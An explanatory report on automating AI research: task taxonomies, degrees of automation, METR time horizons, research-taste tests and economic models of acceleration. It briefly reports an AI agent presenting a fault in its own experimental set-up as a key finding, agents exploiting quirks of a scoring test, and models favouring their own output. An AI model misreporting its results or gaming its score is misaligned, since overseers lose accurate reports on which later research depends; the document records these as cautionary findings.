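# Automating AI research and development, and detecting what it breaks in the economy

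## What is AI research and development, and what would count as automating it?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making better AI systems. Researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose which ideas to pursue, write code, run experiments and train models, which are programs that learn from data and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Until recently, people did almost all of this work. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are models that operate a computer and work through many steps without new instructions, write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the other work. If agents did all of it, AI could improve much faster, and the effects would reach labour markets, banks, public budgets and political systems that change slowly.

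Definitions of AI R&D vary. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, such as collecting data, inventing training procedures and designing chips for AI. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) covers only the daily tasks of AI researchers and engineers and excludes chip design. The difference matters when judging whether AI R&D has been automated, because a company could automate every task on Owen's list and still have to wait for a factory to make its next chips.

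### The six phases of the work

Economists usually study automation task by task, because a technology may automate only part of a job. In the United States, their standard source is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. O*NET is too coarse for AI research, because a single task in its nearest entry, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, would cover most of what an AI researcher does in a day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a finer list in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work into six phases and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI has since used the list to sort what its own agents do.

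A single idea can pass through all six. Suppose a team has a new recipe for post-training, the stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

- Decide: judge whether a recipe that worked on a small model deserves a trial on a large one.
- Design: plan the experiment, including what to compare the new model with.
- Build: write the code for the experiment.
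- Run: watch the training run, catch faults as they appear and get it back on course.
- Analyze: work out whether the recipe caused the better score.
- Communicate: write a memo with the main findings for whoever decides what comes next.

In practice the order is loose. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who described moving back and forth. A bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment starts a smaller cycle of guesses and tests inside the larger one. All eight said engineering and debugging take a lot of time. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter a great deal to a project, although these seemed to take little dedicated time. Eight interviews from 2024 can't establish how researchers divide their days now, but they show why the share of working hours that AI takes over is a poor guide to the share of progress it accounts for.

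Epoch AI's list also describes the work as people do it. Researchers write memos so that colleagues can read them, but AI systems might share results in some other way, or make progress using methods completely unlike those of human researchers. Some tasks on the list could therefore become unnecessary without ever being automated, and new ones could appear.

### What goes into AI progress

Research labour is the first input, and the one that automation changes directly. It needs computing power (compute) to test ideas (experiment compute) and to produce the finished model (training compute). The remaining input is data: text, images, records of people doing tasks, and practice environments in which a model can attempt a problem and receive a score.

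Experiments and other exploratory work cost more than the training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with just under 10% going to final training runs. They put the share at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending covered experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so exploratory work's share of computation is probably somewhat smaller than its share of spending.

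Anthropic's spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company's expenses totaled $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Automation makes these inputs harder to separate. Agents do research labour but run on chips, so a company that runs more of them may have fewer chips left for the experiments they propose. Three of Owen's interviewees raised compute as a practical obstacle for this reason. Agents can also produce data. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments, far more than one person could have built. Estimates of how much automation would speed up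 progress depend heavily on how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute, which is a property of what economists call the production function.

Researchers express better methods in the same units as computing power. A compute multiplier is an improvement that gives the same capability for less training compute. Take a model that needed 100 units of compute. A better way of filtering its data lets researchers match it with 50 units, a multiplier of 2. A change in the model's design then cuts the requirement from 50 units to about 33, a multiplier of 1.5. Together the two improvements give a multiplier of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this accumulated gain:

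effective compute = training compute × gain from better methods

If the company now trains a new model with 400 units and uses both improvements, its effective compute is 400 × 3 = 1,200 units. That is twelve times the starting figure. The company got a factor of four by paying for more computing and a factor of three from research.

The sum assumes that the improvements do not overlap and that a gain found in a small trial holds in a large run. Researchers use some of their experiment compute to check the second assumption. Companies also tend to measure multipliers by training loss, a model's error in predicting data, but a drop in loss is only a rough guide to how much more useful work the model can do.

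### Degrees of automation

Spell-checkers and programming languages automate parts of research in a weak sense, so the word needs grades. Four are enough for most purposes.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| Intern | Completes set tasks, including some that would take a skilled person days | Choose and define the tasks, steer, judge the results |
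| Project runner | Takes a broad goal through design, code, experiments and analysis | Set priorities, correct the course, approve the outcome |
| Full automation | Does every step, including choosing directions and judging results, at least as well as the people who did it before | Nothing that the research depends on |

The word "intern" comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had one. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher". OpenAI says this system would work under human supervision, so meeting the goal would not by itself be full automation.

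Epoch AI grades tasks instead of whole systems, on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but companies have begun to use them in their reporting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

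Toner and colleagues order the work from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. Full automation has to include strategy and leadership, and they warn that little evidence about AI's ability to do this work may appear until shortly before it can. A company could report high levels of automation on dozens of engineering tasks for years while people still made the few decisions that determine where the research goes. It could also automate those last stages quickly. Because 26% is consistent with both cases, it doesn't mean that a company is a quarter of the way to full automation.

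AI agents' ability to do research is also separate from their authority to do it without people. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "handoff" to mean gradually delegating to agents the tasks of carrying out work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They consider the handoff complete only when agents are both able and permitted to do all three without people. If a company's agents did every step of the research but an executive still approved each release, the company would have fully automated its research without completing the handoff.

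Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their successors, which then do the same. Public debate often confuses this process, which runs through several generations of models, with full automation, which describes who does the work at a given moment. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of recursive self-improvement its classic form in 1965, when he argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion".

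Full automation need not lead to an explosion. Toner and colleagues include a "fizzle" among their scenarios, in which AI takes over more and more of the research but each round of improvement yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. A weaker kind of self-improvement can begin while people are still involved, since models already help to build their successors.

### Change, breakage and the loss of jobs

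An economic or political system breaks when it stops doing its job under new conditions. Faster AI progress would change many things outside the AI companies, but most of those changes would not break anything in this sense. For example, the labour market is still working if companies employ half as many translators as they did ten years earlier and the people who would have become translators find other work. But if so many people claim unemployment benefit at once that the agency cannot pay them, the benefits system has broken, even if every claimant later finds a job.

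Breakage deserves separate attention because other arrangements depend on the system that fails. Landlords and lenders count on benefit payments, and governments count on income tax. Breakage doesn't measure hardship, since a translator who loses a career may suffer more than a claimant whose money comes two months late. Anyone who applies the term has to state first what the system is for and how badly it must perform to count as broken, and people will disagree about both.

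AI could do some economic damage without causing layoffs. Anthropic (2026), in the research agenda of its in-house institute, points to professions that train their senior members through junior posts such as paralegal, junior analyst and associate developer. If AI takes over the junior work and firms stop recruiting, the unemployment rate might barely move. But the profession would no longer have a way to produce experienced people, and the shortage would appear only when today's senior members retired.

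Discussions of AI and jobs often conflate exposure, adoption and displacement, which need separate evidence. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or, in some measures, that people already use it for. Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms and workers. Displacement is the loss of work because AI does what a person would have done, whether workers are dismissed or never hired. For example, if a current model could perform six of a payroll clerk's ten equally important tasks, the clerk's exposure is 60%. If the employer uses AI for two of those six, adoption has begun, but displacement begins only if the employer then needs fewer clerks.

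Owen, summarising earlier economic research, separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes a worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lets a less skilled person do the task. A more productive clerk might take on more accounts. Deskilling could lower clerks' pay without changing their number. Workers can be displaced even if their employer doesn't use AI, if a rival that does takes its customers.

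Exposure scores, which rate how easily machines could do various jobs, have been weak predictors of changes in hiring and wages. According to Owen, they explained perhaps 1 to 10% of those changes during earlier waves of automation. Many current scores are also based on O*NET, according to a review by the O*NET Center, so they use the kind of task descriptions that proved too broad for AI research. Polling by Epoch AI indicates that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

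### Why the speed of research matters outside the laboratory

The pace of AI research helps determine how much time institutions have to adapt. Anthropic's agenda, in a passage about defences against new threats, notes that AI capabilities can advance in months while regulation, insurance and infrastructure respond over years. Suppose a benefits agency needs two years to rebuild its claims system, and models able to cause a surge in claims are three years away at the present rate of progress. The agency would finish a year before the models arrive. If AI research triples its pace, the models arrive after one year and the agency finishes a year too late. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which many years of progress fit into months, which would be a much larger speedup than the one in this example.

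The example assumes that new capabilities reach the economy as soon as they exist, which may not be true. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected such a system to need a great deal of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. Toner and colleagues conclude that if the second group is right, large effects outside AI companies would come some time after automation inside them, and governments could use that time. But they also describe a case in which research accelerates in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate in the wider world. In that case, people outside the companies would not know this period had begun until it was over.

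## Which parts of AI research can AI do now, and which still need people?

As of late 2026, AI agents can do most of the engineering in AI research, often faster than skilled people, and they can run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. They are much worse at choosing the goal and judging whether to believe a result. The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 all predicted that automation over the next five years would concentrate on coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Most underestimated the pace. Only two expected agents to write code and carry out experiments from a plain-language description within five years, but agents were doing both about two years later.

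### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work without help. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the figure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's difficulty. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time:

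probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent spends on them, which is usually several times less than a person would. It also averages over very uneven performance. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

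The length of software tasks that AI can do has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and an hour and a half a year later. A year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours. By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, covers the skills that matter for AI research. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the technology news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,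 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the older results, because at that rate a horizon of 12 hours grows to 40 in a little over six months.

Some models can do even longer tasks when the goal is precisely specified. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing software. One agent reimplemented a 16,000-line program, a job that would take a person weeks.

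### Why the measurement is getting harder

Long tasks are expensive to time, because someone has to pay a professional to spend days on each one. When METR (2026) enlarged its old suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. As a result, Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If horizons double every four months, the top of that range is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on the old suite are unreliable.

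The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

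A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons took little improvement in ability, and the later growth is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

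The biggest difficulty is that the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR designed its original suite so that a computer could score every answer and a newcomer could start without background knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. They also did worse when people graded the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks, since code that passes its tests can still be badly organised or hard to maintain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI reports from its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. These comparisons use an 80% success rate and horizons inferred from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but their direction agrees with what METR found when it changed the grading.

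Adding open-ended tasks fixes part of this problem and creates another. People have to score the answers, which is slow, and they disagree.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives every new model the same research engineering task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

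The human figure reflects one working day, and a person with a month might get much further. Still, the test covers a real part of AI research, because faster training code lets a team run more experiments on the same chips. It also suits AI unusually well, because the score is a single number that an agent can measure after every change without asking anyone.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial that used a similar task but had people work with the AI. It randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the trial only compared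 the two models, it doesn't show how much faster or slower people work with either one than without AI.

Models have also become good at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached near-perfect scores fifteen months later.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 went a step further and let agents decide which experiments to run. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score ran from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers:

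share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model, properly taught, gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined agent time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with each other.

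Two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours a week, so the agents had about ten times as much working time. That advantage is fair in one sense, since a company can buy agent hours far more easily than it can hire researchers. Two other limits matter more. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents never had to work out what success would look like. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent that tries many methods against one score will tend to find some that exploit quirks of the test setting, and researchers can't tell those from methods that work in general by the score alone.

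*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) later tested the approach on more than one problem. Agents at Anthropic worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is much stronger evidence than success on one problem, but the models were small and the failures were "well-characterized", meaning that people had already described each one well enough to measure it.

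### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has tested how well models decide what to try next in research. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it recovered. Various models received only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

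Every moment in the sample is one where the researcher chose badly, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim they do. If a researcher makes nine good decisions for every poor one, the test covers only the poor one, and a model that improved on it could still have done worse on several of the other nine. The judge is also a Claude model and might favour suggestions that resemble its own. Both problems matter less when comparing models with each other, because all of them faced the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence that the models got better at decisions that shape the next hour or so of work.

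AI has done worse on larger decisions. One task in METR's November update asked models to design a new test of AI ability, which is close to the daily work of METR's own staff. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Choosing between research proposals may be the purest test of research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2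 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's newest model scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models have got worse, but it does show that several months of rapid progress elsewhere brought no visible gain on this test.

If experts and other people agree only 77% of the time, the test partly measures opinion. A model could in principle have good taste that differed from the experts', and nobody would know until someone did the research.

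### Doing a whole job

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from that work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

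*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts 65% as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

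That mistake is more serious for automated research than a slow or clumsy program would be. A person who noticed that a fifth of the runs had returned nothing would probably suspect the set-up first. If nobody had been checking a chain of experiments, the false finding would have shaped the next experiment.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when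 they have to judge results.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch maintains its list. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task before publishing the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average scores are more informative than the number of tasks passed, because models will keep failing the remaining tasks if Epoch removes tasks once models can do them.

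### Is taste one more skill?

Anthropic suggests that models might acquire research judgment as they have other abilities, though it considers it unclear whether today's training methods are enough. People once doubted that AI systems could explain a joke or keep track of what another person believes, and models failed at such things before becoming good at them. Anthropic cites the next-step test as an early sign that judgment may follow. It adds that great insights are rare in AI research, where most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents with mediocre judgment could still do most of the work that advances the field.

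The case for a lasting gap rests on how companies train models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but nobody can score a research direction that quickly, because the answer may take months to arrive and may depend on how well people carried the idea out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised inflated claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Anthropic also considers a lasting gap possible. In one of its scenarios, more compute and data don't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress has to wait for a new idea.

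The two sides disagree about whether skill spreads from work that a computer can score to work that it can't. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed, even within one test. Between Epoch's October and November rounds, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% despite a higher score on standard benchmarks. Two rounds a month apart are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that judgment can improve quickly. They also suggest, as do the flat results on TASTE, that judgment doesn't automatically improve when benchmark scores do.

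Companies may also find ways to make judgment easier to score. They hold records of thousands of past experiments and their results, and could train models on these to predict which proposals will succeed. That might teach a model to recognise good ideas of a familiar kind, but it would help less with directions nobody has tried.

A model could improve steadily for a long time and still fail almost every complete task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, all of which the work must meet, and a model meets each one independently. If it meets each requirement 82% of the time, it passes the whole task about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it passes 36% of the time, and at 99%, it passes 82% of the time. Requirements in real work aren't independent, so the actual rise would be less steep. But a team that tracks only finished, acceptable work could still see almost no progress for a long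 time and then a rapid change.

### What full automation would still take

In all the successes above, people supplied the problem and a way to score the answer. A system that did every step would have to find problems worth solving and invent ways to score the answers, which is close to the task on which METR's staff found nothing useful. It would also have to question its own results, reject its own work when a rival's was better, and predict which findings from small models will hold in large ones. The supervision project failed at that last step, and a wrong prediction can waste a large training run.

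AI would need to do all this for months. The longest tasks in current tests take a person weeks, and they have a clear end point, which a research programme lacks. An early mistake about direction can also set a programme back more than many bugs would.

METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found that it did substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, largely because of strong results in a contest to train a small language model within a fixed budget. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but said it was uncertain. It made this judgment in September 2026, based on its access to the model and what Anthropic chose to tell it.

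## How much does faster research work speed up AI progress?

If AI made researchers ten times faster, AI progress might only double. Some research work would stay at human speed, and researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Part of AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend more on chips than on research. The effect of faster research on overall progress is simple to calculate from a few quantities, but nobody has measured them well.

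### Work that stays at human speed

Suppose a share h of a research project, counted in the time it took before AI, still goes at human speed. AI does the rest s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a project used to take one unit of time. A fraction h of the work stays at human speed, and agents do the rest s times faster. The human part still takes h, and the automated part takes (1 − h)/s. If h is 0.1 and s is 100, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 units, a speed-up of about 9. If half the work stays at human speed, the speed-up can't exceed 2, however fast the agents are. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

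Once agents are fast, making them faster hardly helps. Raising s from 100 to 1,000 lifts the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving h to 0.05 lifts it to nearly 17. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model to separate these two kinds of improvement. Better technology makes AI more efficient, so the same chips do more research, and more capable, so a smaller share of tasks requires people. When that share limits research, greater capability helps far more than greater efficiency.

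Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. If code becomes quick to write, a team might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. The speed-up can then exceed the formula's limit. How far depends on how well one kind of work or input can replace another.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to cause this.

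The first step defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. Doubling progress then means going from two units to four. Training compute still contributes one, so methods must contribute three, improving three times as fast as before. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

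The second step asks what produces better methods. Researchers need experiment compute to test their ideas, and economists often combine two such inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function:

research effort = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a is the weight of labour, and it is 0.5 if labour and compute count equally. With no extra compute, tripling research effort then takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. By the same calculation, Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for methods becomes 4 to 9 for labour.

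Nine times the labour means that the same people do nine days' work in a day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. Hiring nine times as many people would help much less, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up however many people it hired.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead attributes two-thirds of AI progress to methods and gives labour a weight of 0.55, though it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour speed-up needed to double progress under each assumption.

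| Weight of labour (a) | If methods supply half of progress | If methods supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |

The choice of weights affects how large a labour speed-up is needed to double progress. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that doubling its progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Its staff had estimated that gain at about 4x, so the required labour speed-up would be about 40x. In the table, only a labour weight of 0.3 gives a figure that high. Redwood Research was very sceptical, since its own weights give 5.3x and a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave about 8x.

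The result is also sensitive to how much progress has accelerated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. With equal weights throughout, AI would have to speed up labour 2.6 times to accelerate progress by a factor of 1.3, and 25 times to accelerate it by a factor of 3. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI itself has contributed a factor of 1.7, which implies a labour speed-up of about 6 times.

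All these calculations assume that experiment compute kept growing at its old pace. If a company triples both labour and experiment compute relative to their old paths, methods improve three times as fast, and labour needs a speed-up of only 3 instead of 9. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If compute grew in proportion to labour, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. The incentive doesn't show that Anthropic bought that much compute, so outsiders would need to know how much its experiment compute grew to judge between the two estimates.

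### When labour cannot replace compute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, drops that assumption:

research effort = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace another. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the production function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, and extra labour achieves less and less without extra compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tested its Cobb-Douglas assumption against this more general form because, in its model, computing power grows faster than the number of scientists.

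If compute is fixed and ρ is negative, research effort cannot rise above a certain ceiling, however much labour is added. In the next table, labour and compute have equal weight.

| ρ | σ | Highest possible speed-up in methods | Labour speed-up needed to triple the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit | 9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 42 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | Impossible |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a substitution parameter of −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about 30 times. A value of −1 gives Amdahl's law again, with compute as the limiting factor instead of the work that people still do.

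Tripling the pace takes 12 times the labour when ρ is −0.2 and 9 times when it is 0. Nobody could use today's data to tell these two cases apart, yet the pace has a ceiling only when ρ is −0.2. Current acceleration can therefore rule out very poor substitution but can't show how far the acceleration could go.

### Diminishing returns and the feedback condition

Ideas also get harder to find. Economists write this into an equation for the growth of software, meaning the accumulated gain from better methods:

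growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as software improves.

Research effort therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress steady. If λ equals β, software that doubles every year needs effort that doubles every year. If software grows three times as fast, it multiplies by eight each year, and so must effort. Cotra applies this to Anthropic, where the number of researchers still grows at roughly the old rate. AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace, so the labour speed-up must be higher after several months than at the start. Cotra's rough estimate of that speed-up for autumn 2026 is 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12,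 but Cotra's estimate is so uncertain that the agreement doesn't prove much.

The equation changes if AI does all the research. Suppose a company runs its AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ/β exceeds 1, in which case each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the ratio is below 1, each doubling takes longer. When research effort grows steadily, software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort.

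*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, a ratio of 1.25, citing work by Erdil and colleagues on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. With these values, if the first doubling of software took six months, the tenth would take a little over three and a half. With the same λ and a β of 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 and the tenth doubling would take about eleven months. A ratio slightly above 1 therefore produces an explosion only after many doublings, and at first it would be hard to distinguish from a ratio slightly below 1.

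The estimates are far too imprecise to show whether the ratio is above or below 1. *GATE* allows for about tenfold uncertainty in β. If the range is centred on 0.32, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of software progress itself by almost a factor of ten.

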